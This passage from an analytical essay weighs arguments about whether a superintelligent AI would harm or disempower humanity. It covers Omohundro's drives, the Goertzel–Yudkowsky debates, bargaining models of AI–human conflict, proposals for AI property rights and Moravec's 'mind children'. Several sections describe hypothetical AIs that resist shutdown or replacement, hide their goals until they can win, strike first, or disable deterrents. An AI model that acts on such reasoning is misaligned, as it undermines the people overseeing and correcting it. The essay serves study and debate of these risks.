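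Goertzel has never been comfortable with the thesis. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, argued over a machine that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel admitted that his own definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", put no limit on what the goals could be, but he still felt that this one was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's goals. Muehlhauser was right, because a machine with that goal would have no reason to care about Goertzel's standard.

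The same premise, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, also means that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily despise people for being slow. Sotala pointed out that adults love children who know much less than they do, and that many people value animals, cars and good books. A superintelligence could care about people simply because its builders designed it to.

An AI that wanted people to flourish would also have a reason to keep wanting that. In a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. The AI would refuse to change its goals for the same reason, but unfortunately an AI that wanted paperclips would also refuse to change its own.

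In the same chapter, Yudkowsky described the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. He found the fallacy both in the argument that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe out humanity and in the argument that we should build it because it could cure diseases. He also found it in the prediction that people will starve or watch television once machines can do every job better, since the machines may not choose to do those jobs.

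### Omohundro's chess robot

Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain what would give an AI a motive to harm people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an answer in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless somebody deliberately counteracts it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. A better algorithm would improve every game it plays, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. It must do so carefully, because a change that accidentally altered its goal could ruin all its future chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it will try to prevent that. More matter, energy, space and time would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro concluded that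 the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

In his view, barriers would not help much. If programmers denied the robot access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion at changing itself, it might build a second machine to do the work.

Omohundro also used a theorem from economics to predict that self-improving AIs would develop consistent goals. Suppose a woman prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive from one city to the next for ever, burning petrol and never becoming better off by her own standards. Agents avoid such losses only if they act as though they were maximising a utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is. An AI that could examine its own design would have a reason to remove every such inconsistency in its preferences.

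This part of the argument is weaker. Bostrom noted that an agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them, and that removing them all takes effort. A capable AI might therefore remain as inconsistent as people are. But the chess robot doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to infer that it can't play chess while switched off, so the more worrying drives don't depend on the theorem.

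Giving the AI a modest goal would not necessarily stop it from acquiring ever more resources. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it checks. It could then build better instruments and check again, and each check would make success very slightly more probable. If checking has no downside for the AI, it has no reason to stop acquiring resources for more checks.

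The condition "if checking costs it nothing" is important because programmers could make the AI value saving energy or finishing by Friday. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, accepted that some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, don't produce the drives, but he thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He may have dismissed these exceptions too quickly, because engineers who know about the problem can look for goals that avoid it. The drives are tendencies that somebody must counteract, and Omohundro's argument doesn't prove that doing so is impossible.

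### Is the argument anthropomorphic?

Critics often reply that animals have these drives because they evolved. Living things without a fear of death left fewer descendants, but nobody has to build that fear into a machine. An article on the website Human Progress makes this objection and adds that the goals of a properly designed AI are conditional and under outside control. *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, a 2025 journal article, also says the argument anthropomorphizes machines.

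The objection works against the claim that AIs would fear death, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on fear. His robot avoids being switched off because it could not play chess while off, just as a driver who wants to reach Chicago avoids running out of petrol. Bostrom thought the word "drive" had caused some of the confusion, because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that most people file their tax returns, but nobody supposes that they have a drive to do it.

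Yudkowsky had made anthropomorphism one of his own main themes. He recalled old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist never asked why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. Yudkowsky thought people make the same sort of mistake when they expect a superintelligence to be grateful or to outgrow its goals. He also described a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat Uncomp as though, like a person, it could be in only one place or do only one thing at a time.

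The claim that outside control keeps a "properly designed" AI safe is harder to assess. It is true if "properly designed" means that the AI will accept being switched off. But Omohundro's point was that designers have to build this in deliberately, so people who say that good design solves the problem may agree with him more than they think.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a more precise objection. A chess program searches through possible chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. It could not decide to steal more computing power, however much it had, because stealing is not a chess move. This is true of ordinary chess programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, which had no way to represent its own power supply.

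An AGI would be different, since its abilities would have to include reasoning about plugs, electricity bills and engineers. But it could reason about these things without having goals that concern them. A system could know all about the world and only ever answer questions. Sotala doubted that people would be content with pure advisers. A company that lets an AI act directly will react faster than a rival that waits for humans to approve each suggestion. The drives argument therefore depends partly on the prediction that people will choose to build AIs that act directly, which commercial pressure makes quite plausible.

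### When would it pay to remove people?

A goal that leaves people out doesn't by itself make an attack on them worthwhile. Suppose that an AI wants only paperclips, and makes them in proportion to the resources it controls. If it leaves people alone, they keep a share $s$ of the resources, and there is a probability $p$ that they switch it off before it makes anything. If it attacks, it wins everything with probability $q$ and otherwise gets nothing. Ignoring anything it could gain by trading with people, it expects more paperclips from attacking if

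$$q > (1-p)(1-s).$$

If people hold 5% of the resources and have a 10% chance of switching the AI off, it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 85.5%. A weaker AI will leave people alone, though it cares no more about them than a stronger one does. This is why Bostrom warned against trusting an AI merely because it has cooperated so far. If it came to expect more from destroying humanity than from cooperating, he wrote, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

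The formula also separates two reasons for removing people, which may not be equally strong. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. To an AI that could use the rest, the resources people live on would be worth almost nothing, and even slight concern for people might lead it to leave them the Earth. But an AI would start out on Earth, where the mines, power stations and factories already are, and at that stage people's share of the resources it could reach would look much larger.

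The risk that people would interfere, especially by building a second AI with different goals, might give an AI a stronger reason to act against them. But killing people is only one way to stop them from interfering. An AI able to kill everyone might also be able to take over the chip factories and leave people alive but powerless, which would be disempowerment rather than extinction. For people to go extinct, the AI must also either want the land and energy they need or find killing them easier than guarding against them, and it must have no concern for them that outweighs these reasons.

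### Could it really do this?

A common reply is that cleverness is no match for guns or money. Yudkowsky thought this reply came from comparing professors with generals and billionaires, when the relevant comparison is between humans and other animals. It took human intelligence to invent guns and money. Early humans had no impressive claws or armour, and an observer would not have guessed that they would one day build tanks. Sotala added that an AI could start with whatever it could get by hacking, fraud or persuasion, and that people are easy to manipulate.

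One weakness of the analogy is that humans took many thousands of years to get from spears to tanks, and they had to mine ore, build workshops and learn from failed experiments. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop advanced weapons and molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom, very quickly. Neither he nor Yudkowsky could show how much of that work could be done by thought alone. But the premise is only about a "sufficiently capable" AI, and enough ability would clearly suffice. It remains uncertain whether people will build such a machine, and whether they will have time to correct their mistakes on the way.

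### Goertzel's version of the argument

Goertzel had complained in 2010 that nobody had laid out the case for the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", so he put one together himself. Goertzel built it from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly turn into something with little or no respect for them.
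- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it, which he called a "hard takeoff".
- Unless it starts from a design that somebody has proved safe, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its claims, but he didn't accept them. He objected least to the claim about a random mind, which he called "reasonably plausible", though he was by no means convinced. He thought enough intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages squashing other minds, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. He disagreed much more with the other three claims, for which he had seen no careful argument.

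Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Some of his readers replied that he had misunderstood their worry. They were more afraid that programmers would fail to put good values into a machine in the first place than that those values would later decay.

Yudkowsky had discussed an example, a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and to make that happiness their goal. While such a machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its builders would think they had succeeded. A superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if it had never been trained to tell them apart from happy people. Hibbard rejected Yudkowsky's comparison with simpler systems, and had by then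 replaced the proposal with one in which people's agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness.

The readers had the stronger argument. History shows that values can change a great deal and remain recognisably human as they pass from one human brain to another, but this is weak evidence about what happens when people try to put them into a machine. Still, the readers' reply shows only that the task is difficult, and engineers succeed at many difficult tasks.

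Goertzel accepted that a sudden, or "hard", takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual, which would give people time to study the machines.

The case for a sudden jump relies on feedback. Sotala described a series of AIs that each design a successor twice as fast. If the first design takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Until physical limits intervene, the total stays under four years however many generations there are. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total and then the process dies out. If it leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. A tiny change in the machine could therefore determine whether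 its improvement dies out or keeps growing.

Both calculations are right, but neither establishes the actual numbers for AI. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process could slow even as the machines get smarter. Goertzel's uncertainty was reasonable in 2010, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because the argument about indifference doesn't require a sudden takeoff. A slow takeoff would give people more chances to notice and fix a bad goal, but an AI that was waiting until it could win would have a reason to hide that goal.

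Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on present-day physics, which might be wrong, and on an exact definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He also suspected that any AGI efficient enough to build would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their ethics by experiment, and deciding what to do next once there was a sound theory.

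His doubts about proof were well founded, but they don't make an unproved design any safer. One reader argued that ordinary software nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has specifically tested, so a self-improving AGI would probably have bugs in the parts meant to stop it from killing everyone. Another asked why the machine couldn't fix them itself, and was told that it might not agree with its makers about what counts as a bug. A third pointed out that researchers had many options between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof, and could at least move towards proof.

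The software comparison supports Goertzel's experiments as much as it supports his critics, because programmers find bugs by testing. A different weakness in his plan is that experiments on a robot toddler show how it behaves while adults can overpower it, whereas Bostrom's warning was about what happens once they no longer can.

Goertzel's best point was that showing something scary to be possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". In his summary of the institute's case, there will probably be a hard takeoff, and it will then probably produce an AGI that doesn't keep people around. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of both is 49%, which would be terrifying but is far below "almost surely". The institute's supporters needed much stronger evidence for each step than they had given him.

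He did not think AGI was safe either. He worried more about "nasty humans" who might use early AGIs for destruction, or hastily build a superhuman one that did bad things of its own accord. One reader asked how this last possibility differed from the Scary Idea. The main difference is who would be to blame, because careful builders can also make mistakes.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, and Goertzel again

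In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the renamed Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Engineers who use these techniques "grow" an AI by repeatedly adjusting a huge network of numbers until it performs well. They don't write down the AI's goals, and they can't read them off from the numbers.

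Goertzel answered in a blog post, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he described as having much the same upshot as his 2010 essay. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares treat beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him, pointing out that the book's thesis is about AIs built with current techniques. The correction matters because Goertzel also distrusts those techniques. He doesn't expect large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to become AGI, and his team is building a different kind of system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be better at understanding itself and at acting morally. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and Yudkowsky and Soares have spent years warning against it.

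He made two main points against them.

Goertzel now answered "OK sure, probably" to the claim that a random mind would not care about people. But nobody is going to pick a mind at random, which would be bizarre and difficult. People will build minds that start with some version of human values and serve at least some humans, so we can infer very little about a real AGI from the odds for a random mind.

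This is a good objection to the argument he reconstructed in 2010, and we shouldn't infer the chance of extinction from the number of possible minds. Bostrom had similarly allowed that we can predict a superintelligence's goals if its designers know how to give it the goals they want, or if it is a copy of a human mind that inherits human motives. But he warned that a copied mind's values could become corrupted, and that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build than human values.

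An AI whose goals aren't random can still have the wrong ones. Hibbard's smile-loving machine would have been carefully trained on human happiness, yet a powerful version might still be fatal. Natural selection is a real example of the same problem. It favoured people who had many children, and it shaped their desires accordingly, partly by giving them a desire for sex. But it didn't make them want as many children as possible, and many of their descendants now use contraception.

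The important question is therefore how close an AI's values must be to ours before it spares people. Goertzel's point makes a completely indifferent AI less likely than the random-mind argument suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with values close to ours, but not close enough, would also kill everyone. That may be true if the AI cares about something that only resembles human welfare, as the smile-loving machine does. It seems much less likely if the AI cares about people but gets some of the details wrong. Sotala expected this second kind of AI to create a society that we might find repulsive, even if it never threatened our survival. Experiments on current models can help show which of these errors training tends to produce.

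Goertzel also argued that intelligence and values go together in practice, even if any combination is possible in theory. Mammals, he argued, are generally more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms and tend to be more compassionate. Humans have a wider circle of compassion than most other mammals because their intelligence helps them empathise with creatures unlike themselves. He thought that a mind able to understand the universe deeply while pursuing a narrow, psychopathic goal was possible, but he saw no rational reason to think it likely.

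The pattern he described is real, but it has an explanation that wouldn't apply to an AI. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups where it helps to understand what others feel. Evolution may have made them both intelligent and caring for these reasons, without the intelligence causing the caring. Octopuses are intelligent but mostly live alone, and sometimes eat one another. Honeybees have tiny brains but look after their young with great devotion. Some of Goertzel's earlier readers had mentioned human psychopaths, who can be intelligent without much compassion.

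An AI trained on human writing might instead learn compassion from people who have it. Goertzel pointed to language models as limited evidence of this, because training can influence how they behave. This would be a reason to trust the training, though training could presumably also make a model crueller. It doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings compassion by itself.

Even if compassion does grow with intelligence, the human record is only partly comforting. People have created nature reserves and spent fortunes to save pandas and whales. They have also driven many species to extinction, usually without wishing them any harm, and keep billions of animals on factory farms. A superintelligence that felt about people as people feel about other animals would have some concern for humans, but they might still fare badly. Whether humans survived could depend on how many resources it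 took to keep them alive.

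## Would AIs and people gain more from peace than from conflict?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone if it gained more from peace than from a fight. This would be very good news for anyone who objects that intelligence is not zero-sum, because the AI would only have to be good at working out what benefits it, and nobody would have to give it good values.

### Why don't tall people enslave short people?

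Bostrom's remark about the tallest 90 per cent of a population, who could kill or enslave the rest but do not, comes from a longer answer in the 2003 version of the *Transhumanist FAQ*. The question was whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten people who had not enhanced themselves. Bostrom replied that in any society one group may decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter, and that modern societies guard against this with laws and the means to enforce them. These safeguards work even though citizens are far from equal. Peaceful countries already include people with serious disabilities and people of extraordinary strength or talent, so enhanced citizens would only widen an already wide range of abilities. He also expected a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with the unmodified, rather than two camps. He thought a pact of "the enhanced"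 against "the naturals" was better as fiction than as a prediction.

This is convincing as an argument about enhanced people. Tall people have short spouses, children and friends, and don't think of themselves as a side. They also have a selfish reason to leave short people alone, since nearly everyone is safer if the killing never starts. If the tallest 90 per cent killed the shortest tenth, there would be a new shortest tenth, and after seven rounds of this more than half the population would be dead.

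A world of many AIs might stay peaceful for the same reason, since an AI that helped to rob people would set a precedent that stronger AIs could later use against it. But this would restrain the AIs only if they feared that the robbery would spread to them, and a rule that machines may rob humans but not each other is much clearer than any cut-off in height. Slave-owning societies kept such rules for centuries, protecting the property of free citizens while treating other people as property. The line would be harder to draw if people merged with machines.

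Tall people also need short people as colleagues, customers and taxpayers. If the more powerful group no longer needs the other, the laws may remain in place, but it has less reason to uphold them. Kulveit and colleagues had the same worry about governments that no longer depend on their citizens.

The movement's best-known argument for coexistence doesn't cover the machine Yudkowsky was worried about, one able to take over the planet. Bostrom treated that machine as an exception and relied on its builders to give it "humane inclinations" and make friendliness to humans its top goal. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, the latest version of the FAQ, keeps both the argument and the exception, and cites only Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* on the question.

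### A bigger total doesn't make people safe

Suppose that living alongside people is worth 10 to an AI and 5 to the people, and that eliminating them is worth 11 to the AI and nothing to the people. Coexistence has the larger total, 15 against 11, but the AI still prefers elimination because it cares only about its own share, which is 11 instead of 10.

The AI gains only 1 more from elimination than from peace, so a small change could reverse the choice. If fighting reduced its payoff by 2, elimination would be worth only 9. If trade with people added 2, peace would be worth 12. The AI would also prefer peace if it valued each unit of people's welfare at more than a fifth of a unit of its own.

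People could even give the AI part of what they have in exchange for peace. If they gave it 2 of their 5, it would have 12 and they would have 3, and both would be better off than if the AI eliminated people. But the AI would have to believe that people would keep giving, and people would have to believe that the AI would not take what they gave and then kill them anyway.

### How much would an AI give up to avoid a fight?

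States face the same problem, and political scientists have a standard model of it, which Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon starts by asking why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things and both sides could therefore do better by agreeing at the outset on the division that the war would have produced.

He gives the example of two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each would therefore gain $30 on average from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each person between $31 and $69.

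In general, let $p$ be the chance that the AI would win a war against people, and let $c_A$ and $c_P$ be what the war would cost the AI and the people, as fractions of whatever they are fighting over. Fighting is worth $p - c_A$ to the AI and $1 - p - c_P$ to people. If $x$ is the share that the AI gets in a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal to war whenever

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_P.$$

This range exists however lopsided the contest is. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning, and fighting would use up the equivalent of 2% of the disputed resources. War is then worth 97% of the resources to the AI, so it will accept any deal that leaves people at most 3%, even if it isn't kind and has little fear of losing.

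Three per cent of the Earth's land is slightly more than the area of the European Union, so a smaller humanity could live on it. But that is the most the AI would concede. People's alternative is a 1% chance of winning a terrible war, and an AI that bargained well could push them down towards the least they would accept.

The most the AI will concede is $1 - p + c_A$, which shrinks as the AI gets stronger and eventually falls below what people need to live. If the AI were certain to win ($p = 1$) and would lose only 0.01% of the resources' value by killing everyone ($c_A = 0.0001$), it would leave people at most 0.01% of the resources. Fearon assumed that the two sides could divide what they were fighting over in any proportion, and he thought this was usually realistic because states can add money to a deal or bring in other issues. But survival can't be divided this way, because a person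 who gets only half the food they need will die. If people need 1% of the resources and the AI will concede only 0.01%, no deal would keep everyone alive.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even when a good deal exists, two rational sides may fail to make it or keep it.

One reason is that each side knows things the other does not, and has a motive to mislead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them just by saying its army was good, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made those plans less likely to work. An AI that could defeat people would be in much the same position. People could prevent the attack if the AI explained how it would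 win, but without proof they might think it was bluffing.

The other reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. In many games, people learn to cooperate because they will meet again and can punish a cheat, but here the victim would be dead and unable to punish the killer.

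A big advantage to striking first makes peace harder to keep. Suppose whichever side attacks first, the AI or the people, has an 80% chance of winning the resources, and war sets each side back by the equivalent of 10% of them. A surprise attack is then worth 70% of the resources to either side, so each must get more than 70% to prefer peace, and no division can give both that much.

Changes in power can have the same effect. Suppose people could easily defeat an AI today but would almost certainly lose to it in five years. The AI might sincerely offer to leave them most of the Earth forever, but once it was stronger, it would have no reason to leave them more than the small share it would concede to avoid a war. People who foresaw this would have a reason to switch it off now, and an AI that expected them to do so would have a reason to hide its growing strength or strike first.

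Concessions can make matters worse if they strengthen the other side. In 1939, Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both would rather have avoided. Giving an AI more computers to keep it content would carry the same danger.

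Powell (2006) traces several of these failures to large, rapid shifts in power. This is a reason to care about the speed of AI progress even if one expects AIs to be rational and open to a deal. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust the terms as they go. A sudden takeoff, which Goertzel thought unlikely, might leave them no time for that.

None of this makes war inevitable. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves, and pointed out that the European powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He also noted that a rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. An AI could, for instance, let people keep control of the power stations and chip factories it depended on, but it would then have to trust them not to use that control to delete it.

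### Could property and contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose a way for both sides to build that trust. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that the law should allow AIs to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal is meant to protect people, and it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

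At present, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If it shared only 40% of the company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. An AI that expected to be replaced would have a reason to resist. Laws against resisting would not deter it, because no punishment would be worse than the deletion it already expected.

Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict as a game, using invented numbers:

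| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks too. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

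The obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted, while companies go on making them work. In the game, people who exploit a peaceful AI would then have to leave it part of the 5,000. If they leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500, the AI does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this solution is fragile, because if exploiting a peaceful AI brought in only 3,999, there would not be enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The right would also burden people without benefiting them, so AIs would expect them to revoke it when it became inconvenient.

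A contract not to fight would be no better, because the winner could destroy the courts along with the loser. Salib and Goldstein put their hope in many small contracts that a court could enforce. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It needs people to maintain its computers and gives them the formula for a vaccine in return. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. A side that destroys its trading partner loses the gains from all future trades.

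This answers the problem of the gunslingers. Repetition couldn't help them because each still wanted the other dead. But if one made his living selling boots to the other, and expected to earn more that way than by killing and robbing him, he would want his customer alive.

Trade seems to make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people, who have much else in common and cannot easily replace one another. Trade doesn't always prevent war either. Britain and Germany were trading partners before they went to war in 1914.

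Even in the game, peace would not be automatic. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contracts would add a peaceful solution without removing the violent one, so each side would need some confidence that the other would not attack. If lasting peace were worth 6,000 to each side, trading would be the better choice only if a side thought the chance of an immediate attack was below 50%. If peace were worth 5,100, it would have to think the chance was below about 9%.

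The calculation also gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later trades would, in general, only increase the number needed. That is true if the discount is very small. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and no number of trades would make peace worth more than an attack. An AI might discount that heavily if it expected to be able to replace human workers soon.

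If both sides knew when the trading would end, the arrangement could collapse long before then. The AI would have no reason to spare people after the last trade, so people would want to attack just before it. The AI would then want to attack even earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their peaceful solution requires a game with no fixed end, and argue that AIs could need people for a very long time because of comparative advantage.

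Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would not always prevent conflict. An AI short of computer chips may hire people, because their labor doesn't use any. But people use energy, and an AI short of energy would do better to do the work itself, "seize global power production" and let people starve without power. An AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and run no risk by attacking them. The proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability, though they think trade could restrain some that are much more intelligent.

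The comparison with corporations has a similar limit. Corporations pursue profit at other people's expense, and contract and property law has kept most of them fairly peaceful. But people own them, run them and buy from them, so a corporation that killed everyone would destroy itself. An AI with its own robots would not depend on people like this. Trade with people would make peace worthwhile in the early years, but the AI could use the property it earned to become independent sooner, which might shorten that period.

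Matthew Barnett (2024) shared an early version of the article in a forum post, also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI. He later forecast that AGI could drive wages below subsistence. That forecast is a serious problem for the article's proposal, because an AI's right to make contracts would do little to protect people whose work no longer paid for their food.

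Still, the proposal could be useful for a time. An AI with some prospect of earning what it wants has less reason to risk a revolt than one that expects deletion, and the delay could give people time to learn how to build AIs that care about them. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein also raise the possibility of a cruder deterrent, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. That would raise $c_A$, what the AI would lose by fighting, and so increase what it would concede. But a false alarm could be catastrophic, and a clever AI would try to disable the system first.

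### Would it cost almost nothing to spare the Earth?

Some people think an AI would have no reason to fight over the Earth because there are so many resources elsewhere. A superintelligence could eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches the Earth.

It is easy to work out how much light that is. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius $R$ of about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight reaches it, the light has spread over a sphere with a radius $d$ of about 150 billion metres. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

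$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\times(1.5\times10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that used all the rest would hardly notice the difference.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he will do so only if he wants to. He could also spend it on an enormous number of other things, and his wealth would run out before he had paid for three billion of them.

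Selling something to the AI might not help either. Yudkowsky compares this to raising the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit. Even if Arnault badly wanted one, he could buy it for less elsewhere. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

Yudkowsky also argues that it would not be enough for most AIs to want little. If OpenAI built an AI that went into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that work hard on difficult problems, and a single ambitious one might take all the sunlight. This is a fair point about what companies want, but it doesn't settle whether the other AIs would let one of them take everything.

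Yudkowsky is right that an AI would have no reason to spare people just because doing so takes few resources. He also says that the size of the Solar System hardly matters if the AI does care about them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food takes far more energy, but still a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

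If an AI cares about people even slightly, however, it matters a great deal that sparing them would take so little. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 11, the AI had to value people's welfare at a fifth of its own. If sparing them costs half a billionth of its income, a concern hundreds of millions of times weaker might be enough. The danger then comes mainly from AIs that don't care at all, or that care about something incompatible with leaving people alive. Arnault has no connection with the stranger who wants $77, but an AI that learned from billions of pages of human writing and began by working for people would have some connection with them. Goertzel's point that nobody will pick a mind at random applies here too, though it doesn't prove that the AI will care.

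An AI's loss from sparing the Earth looks smallest when measured in sunlight, because the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun itself as a store of mass and energy for making computers, and an AI that wanted to take it apart would give up far more by leaving it to shine. An AI looking for building material would also give up a lot by sparing the Earth, which holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets. It could light the Earth artificially and mine other planets first, but leaving people alone would still mean giving up more than half a billionth of the available resources. The share would be higher still at the start, while the AI depended on the same mines and power stations as people.

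## If AIs took humanity's place, would that be extinction?

Some people expect AIs to take humanity's place but see them as humanity's heirs, and don't regard this as a disaster or even as extinction. If every human died and machines carried on, that would be extinction in the ordinary sense. But defenders of this succession say either that humanity would live on in its machines, or that its disappearance wouldn't matter much because the machines would preserve whatever made it valuable.

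### Moravec's mind children

Moravec has answered both yes and no. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview with Platt, he said that robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of their parents.

Moravec argues that people pass on their culture, rather than their genes, to these children. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) reprinted on organism.earth, he observes that our distant ancestors inherited almost everything through their genes, whereas people also rely on a growing stock of knowledge in brains, libraries and computers. He writes that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can evolve without human biology, and DNA "will find itself out of a job". In a line from *Robot* quoted on AbeBooks, he expected the machines to "share our goals and values".

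Moravec had several reasons for welcoming this. He argued that human brains evolved for life in small Stone Age tribes, and that they begin to deteriorate just as people start to understand something. He also expected a comet, a change in the climate or an incurable disease to wipe out humanity sooner or later. And he seems to have found human life a little dull, asking Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

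The comet is a good reason to want some minds to be sturdier than ours, but it isn't a reason for people to disappear, since machines that could survive a comet could probably also deflect one.

The comparison with children is less comforting than it sounds. Children don't normally kill their parents, who usually die of old age after years of influencing how their children turn out. In the story Moravec told Platt, a robot company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. The machines there compete and improve until they want the Earth as well. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* also quotes his prediction that people would be "swept away by a tide of cultural change".

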